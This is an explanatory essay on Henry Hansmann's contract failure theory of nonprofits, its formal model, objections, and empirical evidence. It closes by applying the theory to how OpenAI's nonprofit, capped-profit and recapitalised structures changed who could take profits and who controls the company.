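# Hansmann's contract failure theory of nonprofits and the debate over OpenAI's structure

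## How a ban on paying out profits can make a seller more trustworthy

Contract failure theory seeks to explain why nonprofits exist, and why they are common in some trades and almost absent from others. The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann set it out in 1980 in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the Yale Law Journal. He argued that when people pay for things they cannot inspect or judge, they have reason to prefer a seller whose managers are barred from keeping the profits. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) call this the leading economic theory of nonprofit business, though they doubt that it explains enough, and they rank Hansmann's article among the most cited in the history of law reviews. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and the dispute over who should control it has drawn new attention to the theory.

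Hansmann asked what people get from paying a nonprofit that they could not get from paying a company. A business could offer almost anything a nonprofit does, including feeding refugees or broadcasting concerts, and its owners would have every reason to run it efficiently. Yet people who want to fund famine relief give their money to charities.

### What the law forbids

A nonprofit may earn a profit, and many earn large ones, but the law forbids it to give its net earnings to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. Hansmann (1981), in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, calls this prohibition the nondistribution constraint. The nonprofit must keep any surplus and use it for its purposes. It may still pay reasonable wages, even to the people in charge, and a reasonable price for the capital it uses.

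A share in an ordinary company gives its owner both a vote and a claim on the profits. A nonprofit cannot issue such shares, so its founders have to find another way to assign control. Members may elect the board, an outside body may appoint it, or the board may choose its own successors.

Hansmann uses "patron" for both a nonprofit's donors and its customers, because he thinks they are doing much the same thing. Someone who gives to the Metropolitan Opera expects the directors to spend the money on opera, so in effect the donor is buying opera.

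He then classifies nonprofits by where their money comes from and who controls them. A donative nonprofit, such as the relief agency CARE, gets most of its income from gifts, while a commercial nonprofit, such as a nursing home, gets most of its income from fees. A mutual nonprofit is controlled by its patrons, as the American citizens' lobby Common Cause is by its contributors. An entrepreneurial nonprofit, such as most nonprofit hospitals, is controlled by someone else, often a board that picks its own successors. Many organisations mix these types. A university, for example, takes both tuition and gifts, and its alumni may elect some of the trustees while the board picks the rest. The argument that follows matters most for entrepreneurial nonprofits, because their patrons have no vote and depend on the constraint for protection.

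### From contract failure to trust

Markets discipline a profit-seeking firm well when its customers can easily compare rival firms' goods and prices before buying, reach a clear agreement with the firm they choose about what it will supply and what they will pay, tell afterwards whether the firm kept to the agreement, and obtain redress if it did not. Someone buying a bicycle can do all of this. Hansmann calls it contract failure when buyers or donors cannot, so that ordinary contracts no longer discipline the producer.

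Suppose a profit-seeking firm's customers can't tell whether they got what they paid for. Any money the firm saves by delivering less becomes profit that its owners can take, and the customers won't notice or sue. Competition doesn't help an honest rival, because honesty raises its costs and it can't prove that it is honest. Customers who expect this will pay less or not buy at all.

If the same firm were under the nondistribution constraint, its managers could still deliver only half of what they promised, and the customer still couldn't catch them. But the managers would have less motive to cheat, because the money they saved would have to stay in the organisation, where they could spend it only on its purposes or on reasonable pay.

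Hansmann writes that, in legal terms, the nonprofit form makes the producer a fiduciary for its purchasers, someone with a duty to act for their benefit. Purchasers still cannot check the particular service, but a state attorney general or a tax inspector can, at least in principle, check whether money has gone to insiders. Accounts are easier to inspect than how well a confused patient was cared for or whether food reached another continent.

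### Food aid, radio and nursing

CARE is the clearest case. Hansmann imagines a profit-seeking version of it that promises to deliver a hundred pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for ten dollars. The donor will never meet the children and has no simple way to learn whether any milk arrived. A grocer's customer could weigh and taste the same milk. A florist also delivers to someone other than the buyer, but usually to a friend, so the buyer can find out whether the flowers arrived. A profit-seeking CARE is so hard to trust because the person who pays has no link to the person who receives. Nonprofits supply nearly all services of this kind.

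Patrons of listener-funded radio receive the service and can judge its quality. But broadcasting is what economists call a public good: serving one more listener costs almost nothing, and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A listener who sends in fifty dollars therefore hears the same programmes as before and cannot tell whether the money paid for more of them or somebody pocketed it. The ban on paying out profits makes the station's promise to spend the gift on broadcasting easier to believe, but it does not explain why people contribute when they could listen for free. Hansmann takes their willingness as given and asks only which kind of organisation they would choose.

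Nursing home residents who pay for their own care are often too ill or frail to judge its quality, so they have to leave much to the home's discretion. A home whose managers cannot keep the money saved by skimping on care has less reason to abuse that discretion.

In *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1981), Hansmann replied to a critic, Professor Permut, who had surveyed consumers about nonprofits. He acknowledged that contract failure is much weaker among commercial nonprofits than among donative ones, such as food aid charities, because people buying for their own use can see a good part of what they get. About five in six private nursing homes in the United States were then for-profit, as were 57% of day care centres and 73% of recreational camps. Most families evidently chose by comparing what they could observe. Hansmann thought the nonprofit label mattered when the visible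 differences between homes were small, or when the customer was too old, infirm or inexperienced to trust their own judgment.

Hansmann held to a comparison between industries. Nonprofits are a sizeable minority in nursing and day care, but they almost never sell cucumbers or machine screws, where buyers can look after themselves. This modest claim is harder to refute than the claim that most nursing home customers insist on a nonprofit. It also leaves room for other causes, and he himself pointed to legal and other influences on the supply side.

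In the 1980 article, Hansmann thought hospitals were a weak example of his theory, although he listed hospital care among the services that patients find hard to judge. Patients seldom choose and supervise a hospital's services alone. They have a doctor who orders the services for them, and who can judge the nursing and laboratory work and send the next patient elsewhere. Hwang and Lund, however, illustrate the theory with an emergency patient who has no time to shop around.

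Reliance on donors also no longer explained why hospitals were nonprofits. Hansmann writes in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* that most nonprofit hospitals were charitable institutions until the 1920s or 1930s, but that the typical one by then served people who could show they were able to pay. Hospitals, the industry people most readily associate with nonprofits, may therefore be nonprofit more because of their history and favourable legal treatment than because of contract failure.

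### What the form costs

Hansmann also thought nonprofits were slow to grow, even when demand was rising fast, because they cannot sell shares and have to expand on gifts, loans and retained surplus. He based his case for exempting them from corporate income tax on this handicap. The exemption lets them keep more of their surplus, which partly makes up for the capital they cannot raise. He limited the argument to industries where nonprofits are likely to serve consumers better than businesses would, since elsewhere there is no point in helping them grow.

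Another drawback of the ban is inefficiency. It keeps managers from profiting by cheating, but also by running the organization well. No owner has a personal stake in lowering costs either, so waste can persist for years. In his reply to Permut, Hansmann insisted that anyone judging nonprofits in a given industry must weigh these inefficiencies against the trust the ban creates.

Directors can also get around the ban. "Reasonable" pay is a loose standard, and a director who can't take a dividend can take a higher salary, a better office or a shorter week. Hansmann defended the nonprofit form as a "second best". A business will do the job better unless buyers are unable to compare sellers, contract for what they want and check what they receive. In that case, a nonprofit may still serve them better, even if it is less efficient, because it has less reason to cheat.

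### A formal version

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) uses a small mathematical model that assumes a nonprofit's founder can enjoy profits only as perks, and that perks are worth less to the founder than cash. A dollar of profit is therefore worth a dollar to the founder of a business but only d dollars, with d below 1, to the founder of a nonprofit.

In the model, the founder first chooses the legal form, then sells one unit of a product, promising quality Q and collecting the price P. After being paid, the founder decides what quality, q, to deliver. The buyer may see that the product is poor but cannot prove it in court. This assumption differs slightly from Hansmann's theory, which put more weight on what buyers do not know.

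Producing quality q costs c(q), and each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before. Falling short of the promise also costs the founder b per unit in something other than cash, which could be a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The founder's payoff is therefore

- for a business: P − c(q) − b(Q − q)
- for a nonprofit: d × [P − c(q)] − b(Q − q)

The founder receives the price before choosing q, so it doesn't affect the choice. The founder of a business raises quality until the next unit would cost b, the discomfort it saves. The founder of a nonprofit raises it until the next unit would cost b/d, because a dollar not spent on quality would be worth only d to the founder. Since b/d is larger than b, the nonprofit delivers higher quality. The difference shrinks as d approaches 1, and if perks were as good as cash (d = 1), the constraint would have no effect.

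Buyers adjust what they pay to the quality they expect. They offer z for a product of full quality and m less for each unit by which they expect quality to fall short. A founder choosing a legal form therefore weighs the higher price a nonprofit can charge against the inconvenience of having to take profits as perks.

The choice can go either way, as an invented example shows. Suppose the promised quality is 10, buyers pay 80 for full quality, producing quality q costs q²/2, each unit of shortfall causes the founder discomfort worth 4, and d is 0.5. The next unit of quality then costs about q, so the business stops at a quality of 4 and the nonprofit stops at 4/0.5, which is 8.

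| | Business, m = 5 | Nonprofit, m = 5 | Business, m = 8 | Nonprofit, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality delivered | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Price | 50 | 70 | 32 | 64 |
| Production cost | 8 | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Profit | 42 | 38 | 24 | 32 |
| Worth of that profit to the founder | 42 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Discomfort | 24 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Founder's payoff | 18 | 11 | 0 | 8 |

When buyers mind poor quality only moderately (m = 5), the founder does better with a business, 18 against 11. When they mind it a lot (m = 8), the nonprofit wins, 8 against 0. The business's payoff is 48 − 6m and the nonprofit's is 16 − m, so the choice flips at m = 6.4. Nothing here requires a generous founder. A purely selfish one with a reputation to lose would give up the right to the profits, because buyers pay enough extra for the assurance. (The printed wording of the paper's Proposition 2 gets the direction of this result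 backwards; the discussion beneath it and the proof in the appendix have the nonprofit chosen above the threshold, as here.)

In the same example, if the founder could sign an enforceable contract to deliver quality 8, the payoff at m = 8 would be 64 − 32 − 8, or 24. The nonprofit form is second best because it secures the same quality but leaves the founder with only 8. Founders will therefore want it only where no other way of assuring quality would leave them better off. Reputation, competition and certification often would. Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of diamonds, which ordinary companies sell without difficulty because the Gemological Institute of America, itself a nonprofit, can certify the stones.

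The theory also depends on b, the founder's discomfort. If b is zero, both kinds of founder deliver the lowest quality they can, whatever the value of d. A ban on paying out profits weakens the financial incentive to cut quality but doesn't create a motive to maintain it, so the ban helps only if the founder already has one. Warren makes the same point in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, arguing that people who cannot take the profits home will strike a different balance between profit and whatever else they care about.

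The founder's choice also depends on how much money is at stake. A rise in z, the price buyers pay for full quality, is worth its full amount to the founder of a business but, in the example, only half that to the founder of a nonprofit. If z is 100 instead of 80, the switching point moves from m = 6.4 to m = 8.4. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder would give up a lot of cash for perks of little value.

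In a version of the model that includes donors, each further dollar of perks is worth less to the founder than the last. This seems realistic, since a second company car adds less than the first. Even an unrestricted gift to a nonprofit then raises quality, because a founder who already has more perks is less tempted to skimp to get others. A gift to a business doesn't change quality, because the owner values the next dollar of profit as much as before. Donors who care about quality therefore have a reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction. That reason weakens as an organisation's other income grows, because a gift has less effect on an organisation that is already rich. In the model, donations fall by one dollar for each dollar of other income.

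Like customers and donors, some workers commit themselves before the founder acts. Actors who spend years with a repertory company, or doctors who build a practice around one hospital, risk finding later that the owners have taken the gains. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that nonprofit status may reassure them too, which would give hospitals a reason to be nonprofit that has little to do with patients.

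This works only if the founder stays bound by the ban. If the founder could charge a nonprofit's higher price, then turn the organisation into a business and keep the profits, buyers would have no reason to pay extra. Nonprofits in the United States do sometimes become businesses, particularly hospitals, but the law restricts what the new business may do with the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledged some abuses but judged in 2001 that these restrictions left nonprofit status "a pretty credible commitment".

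## Objections to the theory and the evidence on nonprofit quality

In Hansmann's theory, neither a donor to CARE nor a parent paying nursery fees can properly check what the money buys. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that the two face different problems, and that a ban on paying out profits helps only the donor. If he is right, the theory explains charities but explains little about nonprofits funded by sales.

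### Donors and customers

Ellman, a law professor who had helped draft California's nonprofit code, describes the donor's difficulty as one of marginal impact. People who give to CARE may know that it feeds the hungry but not whether their gift fed anyone extra. A donor who earmarks money for poor undergraduates has the same problem, since the university may take the money it would have spent on them and spend it on research. Customers don't have this problem, because someone who buys a carrot receives it and a parent can see that the nursery has admitted the child.

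The ban on distributing profits does help donors, for a reason Ellman takes from the economist Estelle James. A nonprofit has to spend donations on something, and even if donors dislike how it spends them, that is better for them than an owner pocketing the money.

Parents worry about a nursery's quality, and Ellman thought that rules about money could not guarantee it. A nursery can obey all those rules and still buy toys that parents dislike or hire staff whose ideas about children parents reject. He cited data that Jamie Newton of San Francisco State University had collected from people buying child care. A substantial majority found its quality very or moderately easy to judge. The buyers also rated a list of attributes and put a programme's nonprofit or for-profit status last.

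Ellman argues that some parents set up nonprofit nurseries to retain control. No contract can cover every decision the staff will make about a child over the coming year, so the parents keep the power to choose the managers.

Hansmann had already accepted that contract failure is weaker where people buy for their own use. But Ellman goes too far when he denies that rules about money affect quality. He calls it implausible that a business would spend less on care than a nonprofit, because both pay the same wages and rent. A business owner who pays the same wages can still hire fewer staff, however, and keep everything saved that way. Customer control also can't explain most nonprofit hospitals, because their patients have no vote. Ellman suggests that hospitals choose the nonprofit form partly for its tax advantages.

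Newton's survey is harder to answer. Parents who think they can judge a nursery may be wrong, but they won't look for protection they don't think they need. A nonprofit nursery could therefore be more honest than its rivals and still gain no customers from it.

### Leisure instead of cash

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, denies that nonprofits are generally more trustworthy than businesses. It argues that nonprofit managers can still benefit from poor work, because it saves them effort even if they can't keep the money it saves. Both nonprofit managers and business owners will therefore do poor work when customers can't tell it from good work. Since customers do know the price, the article argues that prices will fall until everyone offers only the lowest quality. It also calls it a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's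 gain from cheating with a business owner's, because each does what suits them best.

Leisure fits easily into Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which b is the founder's discomfort at each unit of missing quality and d is what a dollar of profit is worth to the founder of a nonprofit. Suppose that each unit of quality also costs the founder e in effort, whatever the legal form. The founder of a business now stops improving quality when the next unit would cost b − e, and the founder of a nonprofit when it would cost (b − e)/d. With the earlier figures (b = 4, d = 0.5, and a promised quality of 10), they deliver the following:

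| Effort per unit of quality (e) | Quality from the business | Quality from the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both founders cheat, as the article predicts, but the nonprofit's founder cheats less until the effort saved is worth as much to them as a clear conscience or a good name. Each founder weighs their own gain against their own discomfort, and the ban makes the gain smaller, so the argument doesn't depend on comparing one manager's gain with another's. The article's conclusion does hold for managers who care only about money and leisure, but Glaeser and Shleifer's model already implied that.

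The article argues more convincingly that the nonprofit label may attract incompetent and untrustworthy people. Founders who choose the nonprofit form give up profit, and those who run things badly have little profit to give up.

In the model, though, the nonprofit label also attracts conscientious founders. Suppose that in the earlier example there is no cost of effort, and buyers pay 6 less for each unit of quality they expect to be missing. A founder with a discomfort of 4 gets 12 from a business and 10 from a nonprofit, and so starts a business. A founder with a discomfort of 5 gets 12.5 from a business and 15 from a nonprofit, and so starts a nonprofit. Since the label attracts both sorts of founder, a buyer can't tell from theory alone which is more common.

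The threat of losing repeat customers may help keep selfish entrepreneurs honest. Choi (2014), in *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations*, offers a reason why even they might choose the nonprofit form. Customers who eventually discover that a seller has cheated can go elsewhere, and a smaller threat of losing business is enough to deter a seller who has less to gain by cheating.

### Who enforces the ban

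The theory fails if managers can ignore the ban on distributing profits. A company's shareholders have money at stake and can sue, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. Ellman notes that traditional law lets only the state attorney general and board members sue a nonprofit hospital for misusing its funds. Most donors would find it too expensive to police a charity themselves. The attorney general is supposed to do it for them, but Ellman thought state enforcement was often inadequate because the states were unwilling to pay for it. The tax authorities usually respond to abuse by withdrawing the organisation's tax privileges, which hurts the charity as well as whoever took the money. In the model, weak enforcement pushes d towards 1, where the two legal forms deliver the same quality.

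Lawmakers can make the rules cheaper to enforce. A flat ban on deals between a nonprofit and its directors leaves little to argue about in court, but it would also stop a director from selling a college office supplies at cost. California compromised by requiring anyone defending such a deal to prove that it was fair and that the organisation could not have got better terms elsewhere.

Danish experience suggests that a ban can hold without much policing. Denmark has many enterprise foundations, which are nonprofits that control ordinary companies. Their regulator checks only that they obey the law and their own charters, and it can replace directors only for gross violations. Yet *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen 2018, published in the Journal of Legal Analysis in 2021) reports very few known cases of directors enriching themselves through side deals. Hansmann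 and Thomsen think one reason may be that the foundations must file audited accounts disclosing every transaction in which a director has a conflict of interest.

### Nonprofits that own breweries

Danish foundations pose a different problem for the theory. They control companies such as the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, and beer drinkers need no protection from a brewer's profit motive. Hansmann and Thomsen concede that reassuring consumers "can have little to do with" why these companies have nonprofit owners.

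One defense of the theory is to treat the founder as the patron. A founder near the end of life wants the company to continue as a monument, and gives it to a foundation whose directors can't profit from betraying that wish. This is an extreme form of contract failure, because a dead founder can't check whether the directors honor the wish. But if customers, donors and dead founders can all be patrons, few nonprofits could count as evidence against the theory.

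Hansmann also argued from the fact that nonprofits are rare in trades where buyers can protect themselves. The Danish companies weaken this argument too. He was writing about the United States, where foundations often owned companies until a 1969 tax law barred private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. That law may explain some of the scarcity he saw.

Hansmann had also expected nonprofits to suffer from agency costs, the waste that follows when nobody in charge gains from efficiency, but he and Thomsen looked for these costs and did not find them. Foundation directors choose their own successors, and the regulator is the only outsider that can remove them. They earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies received, and got no bonus for good results. Yet earlier studies had found that foundation-owned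 companies earn about the same return on equity as other Danish companies.

That comparison may overstate how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable ordinary companies, which then drop out of the Danish figures, while foundations generally refuse to sell. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their rivals.

Hansmann and Thomsen therefore compared foundations with one another, using data on 110 companies from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation from 0 to 5 on arrangements likely to make its directors view the company as an owner would, such as having a separate office or sharing few directors with the company. The average return on assets was 5%, and each extra point was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%,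 compared with 3.8% for the others.

Profitable companies can more easily afford separate boards and offices, so success may partly explain why they have them. However, the scores that 84 of the foundations would have had in 1998 predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while profits in 1998 did not. The link disappeared when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, but the scores barely changed in those years, so there was little variation to test.

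Foundations that controlled banks did much worse. Of 17 Danish savings associations that became foundation-controlled companies after 1988, only six survived to 2009, and some of the failures followed reckless lending by the banks and poor supervision by the foundations. The law had required more than half of each foundation's directors to also sit on the bank's board, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen also suspect that directors feel more loyalty to the life's work of a famous founder than to a structure the state created.

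All these figures measure profit, so they are evidence about whether nonprofit control is wasteful, but little evidence about whether it makes a company more trustworthy. Eldar and Orberg (2026), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, distinguish nonprofits that control a company for its income from those that do so to hold it to a social mission. The first group wants a high return on assets, but the second can't tell from that return whether the company has kept to its mission.

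### Nursing homes

Testing whether nonprofits are more trustworthy requires comparing them with businesses that sell the same service. Researchers have done this many times, especially in health care, but the reviews that Malani and David consulted for *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?* (2008) found the results inconclusive. The theory itself partly explains why, since researchers will also struggle to measure any aspect of quality that neither patients nor courts can measure.

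A 2002 study by Chou, which Malani and David describe, comes closest to testing Hansmann's mechanism. Chou compared nursing home residents whose families could monitor the home with residents who had no family to do so. Nonprofit homes gave better care than for-profit homes, but only to residents without family. This is what one would expect if the profit motive leads homes to give worse care when nobody is monitoring them. Malani and David object that a court could have verified many of the health outcomes Chou used, and that the study did not account for price. They also find it puzzling that residents without family apparently did not seek out nonprofit homes, where they would have received better care.

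If buyers valued the nonprofit label, nonprofit nursing homes should be able to charge more than otherwise identical for-profit homes. Philipson looked for such a premium in 2000 and found no statistically significant difference in price. Malani and David give this result little weight because government rules distort nursing home prices.

Jones, Propper and Smith (2017), in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, studied what happened when consumers in the American nursing home market gained better information. The nonprofit share of the market fell as some homes closed and others changed their legal form, and the worst nonprofit homes were the most likely to close or convert. This suggests that poorly informed buyers had trusted the nonprofit label, as Hansmann's theory predicts. But some of the homes that benefited from that trust were evidently bad, which supports the claim in *Rethinking the contract-failure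 theory* that poor providers can easily adopt the nonprofit form. The result does not show whether the average nonprofit home was better than the average for-profit home.

### Whether buyers know

The public tends to trust nonprofits, though often without knowing much about them. Malani and David cite surveys from 1985 to 2000 in which about two-thirds of respondents thought nonprofit hospitals more trustworthy than for-profit ones. A majority also thought for-profit hospitals gave better care, and a third could not coherently explain what a nonprofit was. In a 1993 survey of parents using nonprofit day care, only 56% knew their centre was a nonprofit, and 14% said this had been important in choosing it.

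Malani and David reasoned that if nonprofit status reassures customers, nonprofits would mention it in their advertising, since doing so costs almost nothing. They checked the websites of 741 nonprofit hospitals and 668 nonprofit nursing homes across the United States. They also looked up nonprofit hospitals, nursing homes and child care providers in the yellow pages of ten medium-sized cities. For comparison, they counted how often the religious institutions among them mentioned their religion.

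| Share that mentioned | Hospitals | Nursing homes | Child care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status, on the home page | 18% | 26% | not studied |
| Nonprofit status, anywhere on the website | 61% | 65% | not studied |
| Nonprofit status, in the yellow pages | 2.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Religious affiliation, on the home page | 70% | 62% | not studied |
| Religious affiliation, in the yellow pages | 100% | 26% | 56% |

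Accredited child care providers mentioned their accreditation in 77% of listings. Teaching hospitals and others with academic ties mentioned those ties as rarely as nonprofits mentioned their status, but patients may not see treatment by a trainee as an advantage.

The researchers also interviewed the marketing directors of three hospitals. All three said they would mention nonprofit status in their advertisements, other things being equal, because consumers liked it. None knew whether their current yellow pages advertisements mentioned it.

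Malani and David do not call the theory disproved. Hospitals may be addressing doctors, who already know which hospitals are nonprofits, and some customers may take the label as a sign of inefficiency. Still, it is hard to believe that many of the organisations that don't mention their nonprofit status on their home page gave up the right to distribute profits in order to send customers a message. The finding does less damage to Hansmann's claim about managers' incentives, which doesn't depend on whether patients know about the rule against distributing profits.

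### Why the form exists

If buyers seldom choose a nonprofit for its legal form, the reasons for that form must lie largely with founders and funders. Malani, Philipson and David reviewed the empirical studies and found very few that tested a prediction on which the rival theories disagree. If forced to choose, they would pick, with many caveats, the theories in which the people behind nonprofits have altruistic motives. That choice can be reconciled with Hansmann, since Glaeser and Shleifer's model also relies on founders who dislike cheating.

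Altruism may also help answer a question that Malani and David attribute to the theory's critics: why can't car mechanics and lawyers take nonprofit status? Most customers can't judge whether a car needed a new gearbox, so contract failure should be common in car repair. Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, thought that Hansmann's account had held up well overall, but that it emphasised only one of the two things nonprofits have in common. Besides not distributing profits, they mostly work in fields seen as virtuous, such as religion, education and the relief of poverty, and they did so even before the income tax gave them a reason to.

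## What OpenAI's structure allowed investors and insiders to take, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's nonprofit has operated under the nondistribution constraint since 2015. But since 2019 a separate company it controls has done most of the work and earned most of the money, and that company may pay profits to investors and employees. OpenAI at first limited how much they could take, but removed the limit in 2025.

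| Version | Who may receive profits | Up to what limit | Who controls the company | Who can enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 nonprofit | Nobody | Reasonable pay only | The nonprofit's board | State attorneys general and tax authorities |
| 2019 capped-profit company | Investors and employees, then the nonprofit | 100 times the investment in the first round; later limits negotiated | The nonprofit's board | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit |
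| December 2024 plan (abandoned) | All shareholders, including the nonprofit | None | The company's own board | Mainly shareholders |
| May 2025 plan | All shareholders, including the nonprofit | None | The nonprofit | Attorneys general, on terms still under negotiation |
| October 2025 recapitalisation | Foundation 26%, Microsoft 27%, employees and other investors 47% | None | The Foundation, which appoints the directors | Attorneys general, under charity law and written agreements; large shareholders |

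### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began as a donative nonprofit with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) reports early cash donations of $137 million, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donors could not check whether their gifts had served this mission, just as CARE's donors could not count the meals their gifts provided.

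The nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation, quoted in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*, is stricter than Hansmann's definition. It forbids using the nonprofit's income or assets to benefit directors, officers, members or "any private person".

By 2019 the founders thought they would need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They set up a partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and offer employees something like shares. The partnership paid the returns, so the nonprofit's own ban on distributing profits stayed in place. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and investors and staff signed agreements that OpenAI's charter, a statement of its principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI 2019).

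First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that the investment was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose its terms. The online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits". The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the first-round cap rise over time. Outsiders therefore never knew how much investors could take in total.

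Paying outside investors didn't in itself break Hansmann's rule, which allows a reasonable price for capital and bars payments only to the people in control. It is harder to say whether the price was reasonable. A return at the hundredfold cap over ten years is about 58% a year, but a laboratory with no products could easily have returned nothing. If investors had a one in fifty chance of reaching the cap and otherwise lost everything, they would on average have doubled their money.

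The cap did less to serve the rule's purpose. A ban on paying out profits weakens the temptation to cut corners from the first dollar of profit, but a cap of 100 times the investment leaves that temptation unchanged until investors have received that much. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, d would be 1 for an investor below the cap and 0 above it. The cap would share an enormous windfall with the public, but it gave people little reason to trust the company before the windfall arrived, so they had to rely on the board for that assurance.

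Some directors also had money at stake, though. Three of the eight directors in March 2019 were employees, and the rules let a minority of the board hold stakes in the partnership. Only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts. Equity can be part of reasonable pay, so employee equity may comply with the letter of Hansmann's rule. But it works against the rule's purpose because equity, unlike a fixed salary, can gain value when a company cuts corners. The voting restriction was an attempt to fix this.

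### The attempt to dismiss Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and no investor, including Microsoft, had a vote. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

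The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't run a laboratory without staff or without Microsoft's money and computers. Many employees also expected to sell some of their equity soon, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may have had other motives, such as loyalty to Altman or anger at how little the board explained. Still, people with a claim on the profits but no vote had reversed the board's decision. The nondistribution constraint doesn't protect a nonprofit from people who can pressure it by threatening to leave.

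### What changed when the cap went

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end both the cap and the nonprofit's control. It said that investors would provide the money it now needed only in exchange for conventional shares. Some investors had already made this a condition. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* explains that $6.6 billion raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional business. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run all of OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit would own some of its shares and fund work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would still have been barred from distributing profits, but it would no longer have controlled the business that this ban was meant to make trustworthy.

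In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It still dropped the cap on investors' returns. In a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make a huge windfall less likely, but that also means a high cap would cost investors little. His argument for removing the cap is therefore stronger for the low caps that later investors had reportedly accepted.

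The recapitalisation took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion. Every shareholder now gains in proportion to their shares, so the investor who put in $10 million is no longer limited to $1 billion.

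Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful the company becomes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), published by a group campaigning to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control, puts the nonprofit's earlier stake at about 2%, plus all profits above the caps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone else could have taken at most $1 trillion between them before all the caps were reached:

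| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation gets more from ordinary shares than it would have under the old limit on investors' combined returns, until total payouts reach about 1.35 times that limit. Above that level, it gets 74 cents less of each additional dollar. The actual limit is secret, so outsiders can't calculate the level in dollars.

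The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares it covers, so the warrant could make up some or much of the loss. A nonprofit may want more money even though it can't distribute it, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

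### Who controls the company now

The Foundation has a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. Ebrahim writes that by holding only 26%, the nonprofit's board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but this confuses its share of the profits with its share of control.

Other shareholders gained some control, whereas in 2019 the investors who received profits had no vote. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This power is weak. If votes are proportional to shares and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft's support.

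OpenAI now resembles the Danish enterprise foundations, but its two boards overlap heavily. When the recapitalisation closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board. This doesn't break Hansmann's rule, since a second board seat is not a share of profits, but it works against the rule's purpose because the same people must consider shareholders' interests in one role and serve only the mission in the other. In Denmark, shared directors were associated with lower profits, though that is weak evidence about how well a shared board protects a mission.

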